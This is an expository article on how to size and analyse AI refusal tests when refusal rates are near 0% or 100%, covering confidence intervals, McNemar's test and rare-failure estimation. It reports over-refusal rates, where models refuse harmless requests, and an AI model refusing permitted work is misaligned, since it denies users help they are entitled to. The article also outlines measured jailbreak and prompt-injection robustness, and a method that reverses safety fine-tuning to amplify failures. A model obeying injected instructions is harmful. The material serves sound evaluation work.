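# How to allocate samples in AI refusal tests when refusal rates are near 0% or 100%

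## Refusal tests and why their results bunch near 0% or 100%

A refusal test measures how often a language model declines users' requests. Developers run these tests before releasing a model to check whether it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, and both they and outside evaluators repeat the tests when the model or its settings change. On many of these tests, recent models refuse almost every harmful request or answer almost every harmless one. Running another thousand prompts on such a test costs as much as running the first thousand and may show no difference between two models, so an evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose where to add prompts.

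In a refusal test, the evaluator assembles a battery, which is a fixed set of prompts of one kind, and sends each prompt to the model under the same settings. The system prompt, a block of standing instructions that a product places before the user's first message, is an important setting. A grader then labels each answer as a refusal or not. The grader may be a person, a rule that matches phrases such as "I cannot help", or another language model. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model refuses to answer, so 190 refusals on 200 prompts is a rate of 95%.

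Simple rules have trouble classifying partial refusals and answers that open with a warning and then comply, so large tests tend to use models as graders. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. They used two grader models from different families, and each grader classified every answer as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance.

They needed three labels because refusing is not quite the same as being harmless. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives an example in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a system card is the report a developer publishes alongside a new model). The model declined to name an injection dose the user asked for, then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many such answers. The company therefore reports a harmless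 response rate, the share of harmful prompts where the model's answer did not facilitate the harm. This distinction changes little in planning a test, since each answer is still either a failure or not. A failure here means the unwanted outcome on a prompt, either compliance with a harmful request or refusal of a harmless one.

### Three kinds of battery

Direct harmful requests state their purpose openly. Current models from the large developers refuse nearly all of them, so the refusal rate is close to 100%.

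Harmless requests that sound alarming push the refusal rate the other way, towards 0%. Testers use them to detect over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Two public test sets of this type are XSTest, which pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure, and OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts superficially resemble dangerous ones. For example, Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, refused an OR-Bench request for help with a website for debatable content and free speech.

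Adversarially disguised requests have no typical refusal rate. Some merely leave the bad intent unstated. Others are jailbreaks, prompts that an attacker has shaped to get around a model's refusal training. The rate depends heavily on which models the attacker targeted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacker models wrote against OpenAI's past GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor, refused 10.3% of the severe biological requests, while GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2% of the same prompts. On the cybersecurity requests, the rate rose from 59.0% to 91.5%. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of its training data, so training against the same attacker doesn't fully explain the jump.

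That episode partly explains the bunching. Developers train their models on the behaviour that the batteries measure, so the models improve while a fixed battery stays equally hard. Direct harmful requests and plainly harmless ones also push rates towards the limits, because they are chosen to have a clear right answer and a competent model has little reason to get it wrong. The battery becomes saturated, meaning that the models under comparison all score too close to the limit for it to separate them.

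Saturation depends on both the test battery and the models, and many models score far from 0% or 100%. On OR-Bench, Al Hasan and Biswas found that Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of the harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of the harmful ones. Across all 21 models, the two failure rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). An evaluator therefore cannot infer one rate from the other and has to budget samples for both kinds of prompt.

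### Rates in current system cards

The limits are a practical problem for the newest commercial models. OpenAI measured how well GPT-6 Astra withstands indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will read while it works. Robustness rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. On tests of the instruction hierarchy, where a user tries to override instructions from the developer or operator, the figure was 99.99%, which OpenAI describes as saturated. These figures are not strictly refusal rates, since the right response to a planted instruction is usually to ignore it and carry on with the task. But each trial still ends in success or failure, so the arithmetic near 100% is the same.

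Such figures are easier to compare as failure counts. A rise from 96.23% to 99.79% cuts failures from 377 to 21 per 10,000 attempts, about eighteenfold, so a test at 96.23% can still show a large improvement. At 99.99%, a better model could remove only the one remaining failure per 10,000. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because they had so little room left to show improvement, and had earlier replaced its saturated standard set of harmful requests.

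Anthropic's September card reports actual refusal results for single prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Its tables give separate results for the API (the interface for programmers), tested without a system prompt, and for claude.ai (the consumer product), which has one.

| Model | Harmful requests, API: harmless answers | Harmful requests, claude.ai: harmless answers | Harmless requests, API: refusals | Harmless requests, claude.ai: refusals |
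|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (±0.73) | 99.53% (±0.08) | 0% | 0.34% (±0.06) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% (±0.16) | 98.54% (±0.14) | 0.09% (±0.02) | 0.47% (±0.08) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (±0.15) | 99.20% (±0.07) | 0.59% (±0.05) | 1.54% (±0.10) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% (±0.21) | 99.54% (±0.07) | 0.01% (±0.01) | 0.59% (±0.08) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% (±0.20) | not available | 0.03% (±0.02) | not available |

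On the API, all five models refuse fewer than six harmless requests in a thousand. Their scores on harmful requests are further from the limit there, but with the system prompt in place, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 differ by only 0.01 percentage points. Results on narrower topics can bunch even closer to the limit. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, one of the five models gave harmless answers to 99.95% of the harmful child-safety prompts and the other four to 100%, so comparing those four on these prompts could not have shown a difference.

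Anthropic gives error bars in these tables but no prompt counts. Its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives both. Anthropic used about 6,000 handwritten prompts for its baseline tests, on which Opus 4.6 gave harmless answers to 99.64% (±0.05) of harmful requests and refused 0.68% (±0.07) of harmless ones. Because these tests had saturated, the company generated 140,000 harder prompts, half of them harmful requests with less explicit intent and half harmless requests with elaborate justifications. On the 70,000 harmful requests, Opus 4.6 scored 99.18% and its predecessor Opus 4.5 scored 99.28%. The difference was statistically significant, which Anthropic attributed largely to the number of samples. Its reviewers read the answers and found no meaningful difference in safety.

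Estimates are much less precise on tests where the models might differ. Anthropic also runs multi-turn tests, in which a simulated user steers a whole conversation towards harm. On suicide and self-harm, without a system prompt, the five models in the September card behaved appropriately in 54% to 69% of conversations, with error bars of between 9 and 14 points either way, which are too wide to rank the models. This is partly because multi-turn tests are expensive. Policy experts write a specification for each simulated user, and the grader has to judge an entire conversation. One new suite, on influence operations, has 160 conversations. Rates near the middle also produce wider error bars than rates near 0% or 100% from the same number of trials. The contrast with an error bar of 0.02 points on a battery that hardly any model fails still fairly illustrates the allocation problem, which is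 how to divide a fixed number of prompts, or a fixed budget, among batteries.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Error bars like these usually show a confidence interval. The prompts in a battery are a sample of the many that someone could have written, so the observed rate will differ somewhat from the true one. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. OpenAI gives an interval of 88.4% to 94.4% for GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% on disguised cybersecurity requests.

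Two intervals side by side are a clumsy way to compare two models. In a paired comparison both models answer the same prompts, and the evaluator compares them prompt by prompt. Suppose an older Model A and a newer Model B each receive the same 200 disguised harmful requests, with these invented results:

| | Model B refuses | Model B complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A refuses** | 188 | 2 | 190 |
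| **Model A complies** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Total** | 194 | 6 | 200 |

Model A refuses 95% of 200 prompts and Model B refuses 97%. The models behave alike on 192 prompts, called concordant pairs, which don't help show which model refuses more. The other 8 are discordant pairs, prompts that only one model refuses. Their share of all prompts is the discordance rate, ψ, here 8 in 200, or 4%. The paired difference, δ, is one model's refusal rate minus the other's, here 97% minus 95%, or 2 points. It comes entirely from the discordant pairs, 6 that only Model B refuses minus 2 that only Model A refuses, so its size can't exceed ψ.

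The number of discordant pairs depends on which prompts each model failed, not just on the two refusal rates. If Model B failed only on prompts that Model A also failed, there would be 4 discordant pairs, all in B's favour. If the models failed on entirely different prompts, there would be 16, with 10 in B's favour and 6 in A's. The first pattern is much better evidence that B is the safer model, yet both would appear in a system card as 95% and 97%.

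Pairing also guards against changes in the test battery. Claude Fable 5 scored 98.51% harmless answers on claude.ai in Anthropic's July card and 99.54% in the September card. Anthropic attributes such shifts to routine updates of its evaluations. This shift is about as large as the gap between the highest and lowest of the four models' claude.ai scores in September, so someone comparing a new model's September score with an old model's July score could easily mistake a change in the test for an improvement in safety.

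Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a stated size. Evaluators commonly plan for 80%, which means accepting that they will miss one in five real differences of that size. Power is low on a saturated battery because discordant pairs are rare.

### Three claims an evaluator may want to support

How many prompts are enough depends on what the evaluator hopes to be able to say afterwards, and system cards often leave this unstated.

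The evaluator may want to claim that one model's failure rate is below some bound, say 1%. A rate near 0% is what the evaluator hopes for, but the test needs enough prompts for the whole confidence interval to fall below the bound. A score of 0% is not enough by itself, because a model that fails once in 5,000 prompts will usually get through a few hundred without a failure. The bound also applies only to the kind of prompt tested. When GPT-6 Astra made no attacks on planted targets in one security test, OpenAI cautioned that this result did not establish how the model would behave in other settings.

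Evidence that two models differ comes from discordant pairs, where one model refuses a prompt and the other answers it. When the models' refusal rates are both near 0% or both near 100%, these pairs are rare, so the test is a poor use of money unless the evaluator has enough prompts for rare disagreements to add up. Even then, a statistically significant difference may be too small to matter, as the Opus 4.6 result illustrates. An evaluator who has decided beforehand how small a difference would still matter can tell when to stop sampling.

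The evaluator may instead want to show that a change did no harm, for instance that a new system prompt has not made the model more compliant with dangerous requests. This requires a margin, the largest worsening the evaluator would tolerate, and data that rule out anything larger. A nonsignificant difference is not enough. OpenAI notes that Astra's regression on hateful image requests is not statistically significant, but that result is consistent both with a model that did not get worse and with a test too small to show that it did. Frequent agreement between the models helps, because the difference δ cannot exceed the discordance rate ψ, so a very low ψ rules out a large loss. The evaluator still has to use prompts on which the loss would appear, since even perfect agreement on blunt requests is weak evidence about jailbreaks.

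Suppose both models refuse all 200 prompts in a battery. That is enough prompts to show that Model B fails on fewer than 2% of such prompts, but far too few to show that it fails on fewer than 0.1%. It is also enough to rule out that B is 2 points worse than A, since a gap of that size would very probably have produced at least one discordant pair. But the results give no indication of which model is safer, and another 200 prompts from the same battery would most likely produce the same result.

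## What one more prompt tells you about a single refusal rate

Each answer in a refusal test is either a failure or not, so counting failures is like counting heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. Let p be the model's true failure rate on one kind of prompt, and n the number of prompts, each chosen independently. Across repeated samples of prompts, the observed failure rate has variance p(1−p)/n. The square root of that variance is the standard error, and the usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate. On harmful requests, the refusal rate is 1−p and its estimate has the same variance, so the evaluator can count either refusals or failures.

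The product p(1−p) is largest when p is 50% and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. With 1,000 prompts, the interval extends about 3.1 percentage points either way at a failure rate of 50%, 0.6 points at 1% and 0.2 points at 0.1%. A saturated battery therefore gives a very precise estimate, yet evaluators need large samples to learn anything more from it.

A standard error of 0.6 percentage points is small in absolute terms but large relative to a failure rate of 1%. The true rate could be 0.5% or 1.5%, and a model that fails 1.5% of the time fails three times as often as one that fails 0.5% of the time. At 50%, an error of 3.1 points is only 6% of the rate. In general, the standard error divided by the failure rate is √((1−p)/(np)). When failures are rare, this is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. To get the standard error down to a tenth of the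 rate, an evaluator needs 100 prompts at 50%, 9,900 at 1% and 99,900 at 0.1%.

When the failure rate is 1%, adding prompts reduces uncertainty slowly, both in percentage points and relative to the rate itself. Doubling the sample from 1,000 prompts to 2,000 narrows the interval from ±0.62 percentage points to ±0.44, which is still almost half the failure rate.

### Information per prompt on two scales

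Fisher information measures how much a single observation contributes to an estimate. For a proportion p, it is one divided by the variance of an estimate from one observation, so each prompt contributes 1/(p(1−p)). This is 4 when p is 50% and about 101 when p is 1%.

Proportional changes are easier to see on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of failure is ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of failures to non-failures. A small step on this scale changes p by p(1−p) times the step, so we convert information about p into information about the log-odds by multiplying it by (p(1−p))². Each prompt gives 1/(p(1−p)) information about p, and therefore p(1−p) about the log-odds, which is 0.25 at a 50% failure rate and 0.0099 at 1%. A prompt at 1% gives about 25 times as much information about the probability as a prompt at 50%, but only about 1/25 as much about the log-odds.

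The right scale depends on the claim. For a product team measuring how many harmless requests its model refuses, percentage points are the natural unit, and a fall from 0.6% to 0.3% means three fewer refusals per thousand requests. Safety improvements on harmful requests tend to be proportional, like the eighteenfold cut in successful prompt injections that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. Halving a small failure rate lowers its log-odds by about 0.7 whether it starts at 1% or 0.1%, but the same number of samples provides only a tenth as much information for detecting that change at 0.1%.

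Sample sizes show the cost. Suppose the evaluator gives each model its own separate set of n prompts, tests at the 5% significance level (two-sided) and wants 80% power. The standard approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. If p₂ is half of p₁, this simplifies to about 7.85 × (6/p₁ − 5).

| Failure rate of the worse model | Information per prompt about the probability | Information per prompt about the log-odds | Prompts per model to detect a halving |
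|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.25 | 55 |
| 10% | 11 | 0.09 | 432 |
| 1% | 101 | 0.0099 | about 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 1,001 | 0.0010 | about 47,000 |

At a failure rate of 1%, those 4,700 prompts produce about 47 failures from the worse model and 23 from the better one. At 0.1%, the much larger sample produces nearly the same numbers. An evaluator looking for a proportional change therefore needs a certain number of failures, and at 1% each takes about 100 prompts to find.

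The order reverses when the gap is fixed in percentage points. Distinguishing 50% from 48% takes about 9,800 prompts per model by the same formula, but distinguishing 2.5% from 0.5%, a fivefold reduction in failures, takes only about 580.

Public test sets are small by these standards. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, simulated the power of eight evaluation suites to detect a halving of a 1% failure rate. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, had 22.6% power, and the largest suite, with 2,100 items, had 59.3%. These percentages are illustrative because Kaur had to assume the failure rates, as published estimates for current models are sparse. If both models receive the same prompts, the required sample size depends instead on the number of discordant pairs, which are prompts where one model fails and the other doesn't.

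### Intervals when failures are few

The Wald interval, the standard textbook confidence interval, is unreliable when refusal rates are near 0% or 100%. Its formula uses the observed rate in place of the unknown true rate, p. If the observed rate is exactly 0% or 100%, the estimated variance is 0, so the interval shrinks to that single value.

A model that fails on 1% of prompts has about a 13% chance of no failures in 200 prompts, and when that happens, the textbook interval excludes the true rate. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed answers, has the same problem, because resampling 200 refusals produces only refusals. With one to three failures in 200, the textbook interval extends below 0%.

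The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one. It includes every p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). Solving for p gives, with k failures and z = 1.96,

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(k(n−k)/n + z²/4)

The first term is the centre of the interval. It is the failure rate the evaluator would get after adding about two imaginary failures and two imaginary successes to the data. Adding them stops the interval from shrinking to zero width.

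The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would occur 2.5% of the time. The interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples, whatever that rate is, but it is usually wider than necessary.

| Failures in 200 prompts | Textbook interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
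|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% | 0% to 1.8% |
| 1 | −0.5% to 1.5% | 0.1% to 2.8% | 0.01% to 2.8% |
| 10 | 2.0% to 8.0% | 2.7% to 9.0% | 2.4% to 9.0% |

The three roughly agree at ten failures, and the choice between them matters less as failures accumulate. It can still matter on a large battery if the model hardly ever fails.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true value. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the textbook formula in large samples.) They drew 100 true success rates evenly from between 0% and 100%, and for each rate generated 200 artificial datasets at each of four sizes, from 3 questions to 100. They repeated this with five random seeds. At 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap interval also fell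 short. The Wilson interval performed well, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these over the exact interval, which they consider too wide.

Their figure of 92.5% understates the problem for refusal tests because it comes from true rates spread evenly, only about one in fifty of which lies within a percentage point of 0% or 100%. For a true failure rate of exactly 1% and 100 prompts, the binomial distribution gives the textbook interval a coverage of about 63%, mainly because 37% of samples contain no failures. Coverage is about the same with 1,000 prompts and a true rate of 0.1%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, had already shown that the textbook interval's coverage is erratic and that common rules for when it is safe are unreliable. For small samples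 they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval based on the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%.

### Zero failures and the rule of three

With no failures, the exact upper bound is simple enough to work out by hand. If the true rate is p, the probability of n prompts without a failure is (1−p)ⁿ. The evaluator looks for the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

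(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1−p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1−p) is very close to −p, which gives the rule of three, p ≈ 3/n. The rule comes from medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give it for samples of more than 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, and urge surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero.

| Prompts without a failure | Rule of three (3/n) | Exact one-sided 95% bound | Upper end of the Wilson 95% interval | Chance of this result if the true rate is 0.1% |
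|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 3.70% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 1.26% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.30% | 0.38% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.13% | 5% |

The Wilson figures are higher mainly because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% error at the upper end. The upper end of the exact two-sided interval is about 3.7/n for the same reason. Evaluators should therefore say which kind of bound they report.

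Readers also need the number of prompts. Claude Fable 5.1's 0% refusal rate on harmless API requests would imply an upper bound on the true rate of 1% if it came from 300 prompts, and 0.1% if it came from 3,000.

The table also shows that extra prompts have diminishing returns. The first 100 clean answers lower the bound from 100% to 3%. The 2,000 answers between the last two rows lower it by 0.2 points. That still cuts the bound to a third, which may be worth the money if the failure is severe.

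The rule no longer applies once the model fails. One failure in n prompts raises the one-sided bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. Suppose an evaluator plans to use 3,000 prompts to show that a model's failure rate is below 0.1%. A model with a true rate of 0.05% is within that limit, but it will fail at least once in 78% of such tests, which pushes the bound above 0.1%. For an 80% chance of no failures, the true rate must be about a thirteenth of the limit. An evaluator who expects a rate of 0.05% needs about 19,400 prompts and a plan that allows up to 12 failures.

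Bounds are also poor inputs to further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several bounds makes the result increasingly conservative. If an evaluator adds up the 95% upper bounds from five test batteries with zero observed events, the total is much higher than a 95% upper bound on the sum.

A Bayesian analysis gives a full distribution for the failure rate, which an evaluator can use in later decisions, but with no failures the result depends heavily on the prior, meaning the assumptions made before testing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions, and argues for using whatever real information exists. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely, for example, gives an upper 95% limit of about 3/n, while the Jeffreys prior gives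 about 1.9/n. For a refusal test, the real information might be the previous model's failure rate on the same battery. Using it is reasonable if the new model is a minor update, but hard to defend if its training has changed substantially.

### When thousands more prompts are justified

Running thousands of extra prompts on a saturated battery is worthwhile when the claim is that a severe failure is very rare. Even a tiny failure rate can matter if a model receives enough requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day and fails on one in a million, so that on average it produces about one harmful output a day. Few developers would run thousands of prompts to measure that rate if the output were a mild insult, but it is worth measuring if the output is usable help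 with a biological weapon.

Kaur offers a way to relate the number of prompts to how serious a failure would be. Suppose an evaluator is deciding whether the failure rate is p or p/2. Each prompt without a failure multiplies the odds that the rate is p by (1−p)/(1−p/2), or roughly 1−p/2. Halving those odds takes 138 prompts without a failure if p is 1%, 1,386 if p is 0.1%, and 13,862 if p is 0.01%.

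How far the odds should fall depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the evaluator begins with even odds, the odds must fall to 1 in 100 before release is the better choice. By Kaur's calculation, that takes 915 clean prompts at 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. The harm ratio is a judgement, but writing it down lets people debate the size of a test before running it.

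An easier standard is to use enough prompts that a model with the stated failure rate has less than a 5% chance of no failures. This takes 299 prompts for a rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. A run with no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts therefore supports the claim that a model fails less than 1% of the time, even though 520 prompts have little power to detect a halving from that rate. They are too few to support a claim of less than 0.1%, because a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of no failures in 520.

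A single failure can also be stronger evidence than a run with no failures. In Kaur's comparison of 0.1% and 0.05% failure rates on 520 prompts, a run with no failures multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, while exactly one failure multiplies them by 1.54. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the run with no failures is the stronger evidence, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average.

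All of these figures hold only if the prompts are independent and resemble the requests the claim is about. If the claim is about attackers, the evaluator should spend the extra money on disguised requests.

### Estimating failures too rare to count

Direct counting is impractical for very low failure rates. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million graded answers with no failures. Researchers have therefore developed methods that study a rare failure under conditions where it is more common, or that sample more heavily where failures are likely. These methods mostly estimate how often a model fails across many randomly sampled answers to a fixed prompt, not the share of a battery's prompts that it fails.

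Importance sampling is the best-known approach. Angell and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activations to make it more likely to answer harmfully, then sampled from the altered model. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful answer that the alteration made 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of a failure. Their estimates matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

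The weights work only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls the danger under-coverage: an altered model may fail often but rarely write the particular failures that the original is most likely to produce. The estimate is too low if none of those failures turns up, and it jumps if one does, because that failure gets a very large weight. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead sample from the original model and periodically shift effort towards partly written answers that look more likely to end in the failure.

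*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a way to make failures more common by reversing the effects of safety training. The method needs two versions of a model, from before and after a round of fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). As a model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning changes those probabilities, and if it has made a failure rarer, reversing the change should make the failure more common.

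The first step, amplification, does that reversal. For each token, the researchers take the logarithm of its probability before fine-tuning and subtract the logarithm of its probability after. They add α times this difference to the earlier model's log-probabilities, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. An α of −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the earlier model, and positive values go past the earlier model toward more failures.

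In the second step, the researchers choose the value of α at which to measure. They want it high enough to produce failures they can count, but low enough that the logarithm of the failure rate is still rising in a straight line with α. If α is too high, almost every answer fails and the curve flattens. To find a suitable value, they generate a few thousand answers without grading them and measure how far the model's output has moved from the earlier model's. The shape of that movement is a rough guide to the shape of the failure curve.

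Only the third step needs grading. The researchers generate about 1,000 answers at the chosen α, called α*, and count the failures, which gives one point on the line. To estimate the line's slope, they use the token probabilities of each failed answer to calculate how quickly that answer becomes more likely as α rises, then average over all the failures. If the failure rate at α* is P and the slope is s, the estimated failure rate for the fine-tuned model is P × exp(−(α* + 1) × s).

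In the main example, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to write code that compares two secret tokens securely. An answer fails if it uses an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand answers from either version usually contained no failures, and measuring both rates directly took a few hundred thousand answers. At α = 4.5, however, 124 of 1,024 answers failed, which was enough to estimate both rates from a single graded batch.

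Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, for failure rates down to about one in 100,000. Of these, 37 were within a factor of three of the count. One of the misses was about an eighth of the count and another was five times the count. Accuracy within a factor of three would be poor at a failure rate of 50%, but it is useful when the alternative is a count of zero. In 30 of a related set of 49 comparisons, 1,024 answers sampled directly from the target model contained no failure.

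The researchers also applied importance sampling to the same graded batches. It worked well when the amplified model reproduced the target's failures, but on one task where it reproduced none of them, its estimate was 1.3% of the direct count. The straight-line method came within a third of the count on that task. An evaluator can't check beforehand how many kinds of failure the amplified model will miss, so a large disagreement between the two estimates is a useful warning.

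The method's main assumption is that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line from the amplified model back to the real one. This may not hold, and the graded batch shows the curvature only at the point of measurement. All 41 direct counts contained at least five failures, so the results provide little evidence about accuracy for failure rates too low for even a very large direct count to detect. The method gives no estimate when there are too few failures or the slope is not positive.

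The evaluator also needs the full token probabilities of both versions, and both must divide text into tokens the same way. Developers and people working with open weights have this access, but outside testers using a commercial API usually don't. The experiments covered one model, fixed prompts and security flaws in short pieces of code. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on refusals, where a harmful answer can take many more forms than an insecure comparison of two tokens.

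In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) predict a lower bound on how many answers a model will give to each new prompt before its first unsafe one. This is a less demanding goal than estimating a failure rate. They calibrate the bounds to hold for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%. Their method needs only sampled answers and a way to grade them, so an outside tester could use it. It assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, but an attacker has no reason to choose prompts from that distribution.

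## Comparing two models when they almost always agree

When two models both refuse almost all prompts, or almost none, there are few discordant pairs, which are prompts that only one of the models refuses. If each model refuses 99% of harmful requests, 1,000 prompts will produce about 20 discordant pairs at most, and fewer if the models tend to fail on the same prompts. The standard way to analyse these pairs is McNemar's test (1947).

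### McNemar's test

Let b be the number of prompts that only Model A refuses, and c the number that only Model B refuses. The two models' refusal counts differ by b − c, because prompts that both refuse add the same amount to each count.

If the two models have the same true refusal rate, a disagreement is equally likely to go either way. Each discordant pair is then like the toss of a fair coin, with m = b + c tosses in all. The exact two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

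p = 2 × [C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,k)] / 2ᵐ

Here k is the smaller of b and c, and C(m,j) is the number of ways to choose j items from m. If b and c are equal, p is 1.

In the invented comparison of 200 prompts, Model B alone refused six and Model A alone refused two. The p-value is 2 × (1 + 8 + 28)/256, or 0.29, so B's 97% refusal rate against A's 95% is weak evidence that B is safer. At the same refusal rates, if B had failed only on prompts that A also failed, B alone would have refused four prompts and A alone none, giving p = 0.125. If the two had failed on entirely different prompts, those counts would have been ten and six, giving p = 0.45.

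Adding 10,000 prompts that both models refuse would not change any of these p-values. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided version of the test to check whether cheaper ways of running a model make it worse. The paper shows that deleting every concordant pair increases the difference and its standard error by the same factor, so the test's power stays the same.

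An evaluator who treats the two models' paired results as independent can lose a lot of power. In an example from Kübler and colleagues, two models each answer about half the questions correctly and disagree on 10% of them. Treating their results as independent overstates the standard error of the difference by a factor of about 2.2.

### The fewest disagreements that can reach significance

Five discordant pairs cannot reach the 5% level in the exact two-sided test, because even if all five go the same way, p is 2/32, or 0.0625. If there are six and all go the same way, p is 2/64, or 0.031. With more discordant pairs, a less extreme split can still be significant.

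| Discordant pairs | Least uneven split with p below 0.05 | p-value | Prompts that produce this many pairs on average, if ψ = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | – | 1,000 |
| 6 | 6–0 | 0.031 | 1,200 |
| 9 | 8–1 | 0.039 | 1,800 |
| 20 | 15–5 | 0.041 | 4,000 |
| 50 | 33–17 | 0.033 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 61–39 | 0.035 | 20,000 |

An average of six discordant pairs is too few for a reliable test. At a discordance rate of 0.5%, 1,200 prompts have only a 55% chance of producing six or more. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,600 prompts, and the test needs even more if the disagreements don't all go the same way.

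The minimum number of disagreements needed for significance depends on the version of the test. The asymptotic version divides b − c by √(b + c) and compares the result with a normal distribution. For a 4–0 split, it gives p = 0.046, while the exact test gives 0.125. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value, so a 5–0 split gives 0.031 instead of 0.0625. Because the same data can be significant in one version and not in another, an evaluator who expects few disagreements should choose the version before seeing the results.

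*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared these versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test is guaranteed to keep the false-positive rate at or below 5%, but it is stricter than necessary, and its actual rate was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%. The asymptotic test's rate did so in 29% of scenarios, with a maximum of 5.4%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test and advise against reporting the exact one. For the evaluator above, switching to mid-p would reduce the number of prompts needed in the best case from about 1,600 to 1,340.

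A one-sided test can reach significance at the 0.05 level with only five discordant pairs if all five go in the tested direction, since the p-value is then 1/32, or about 0.031. A one-sided test is reasonable if the evaluator decided beforehand to look only for a loss of safety.

### Sample size and the minimum detectable effect

To plan a test, the evaluator needs to know how much the paired difference will vary. Each prompt scores +1 if only Model A refuses it, −1 if only Model B does, and 0 if they agree. The average score is the paired difference, δ. The squared score is 1 when the models disagree and 0 otherwise, so its average is the discordance rate, ψ. The variance of one score is therefore ψ − δ², and the standard error of the average over n prompts is √((ψ − δ²)/n).

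For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Solving for n gives the number of pairs:

n = (z₁₋α/2 + z₁₋β)² × (ψ − δ²) / δ²

where the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the squared sum is 7.85. Since δ² is usually tiny compared with ψ, the minimum detectable effect for a given n is about 2.80√(ψ/n).

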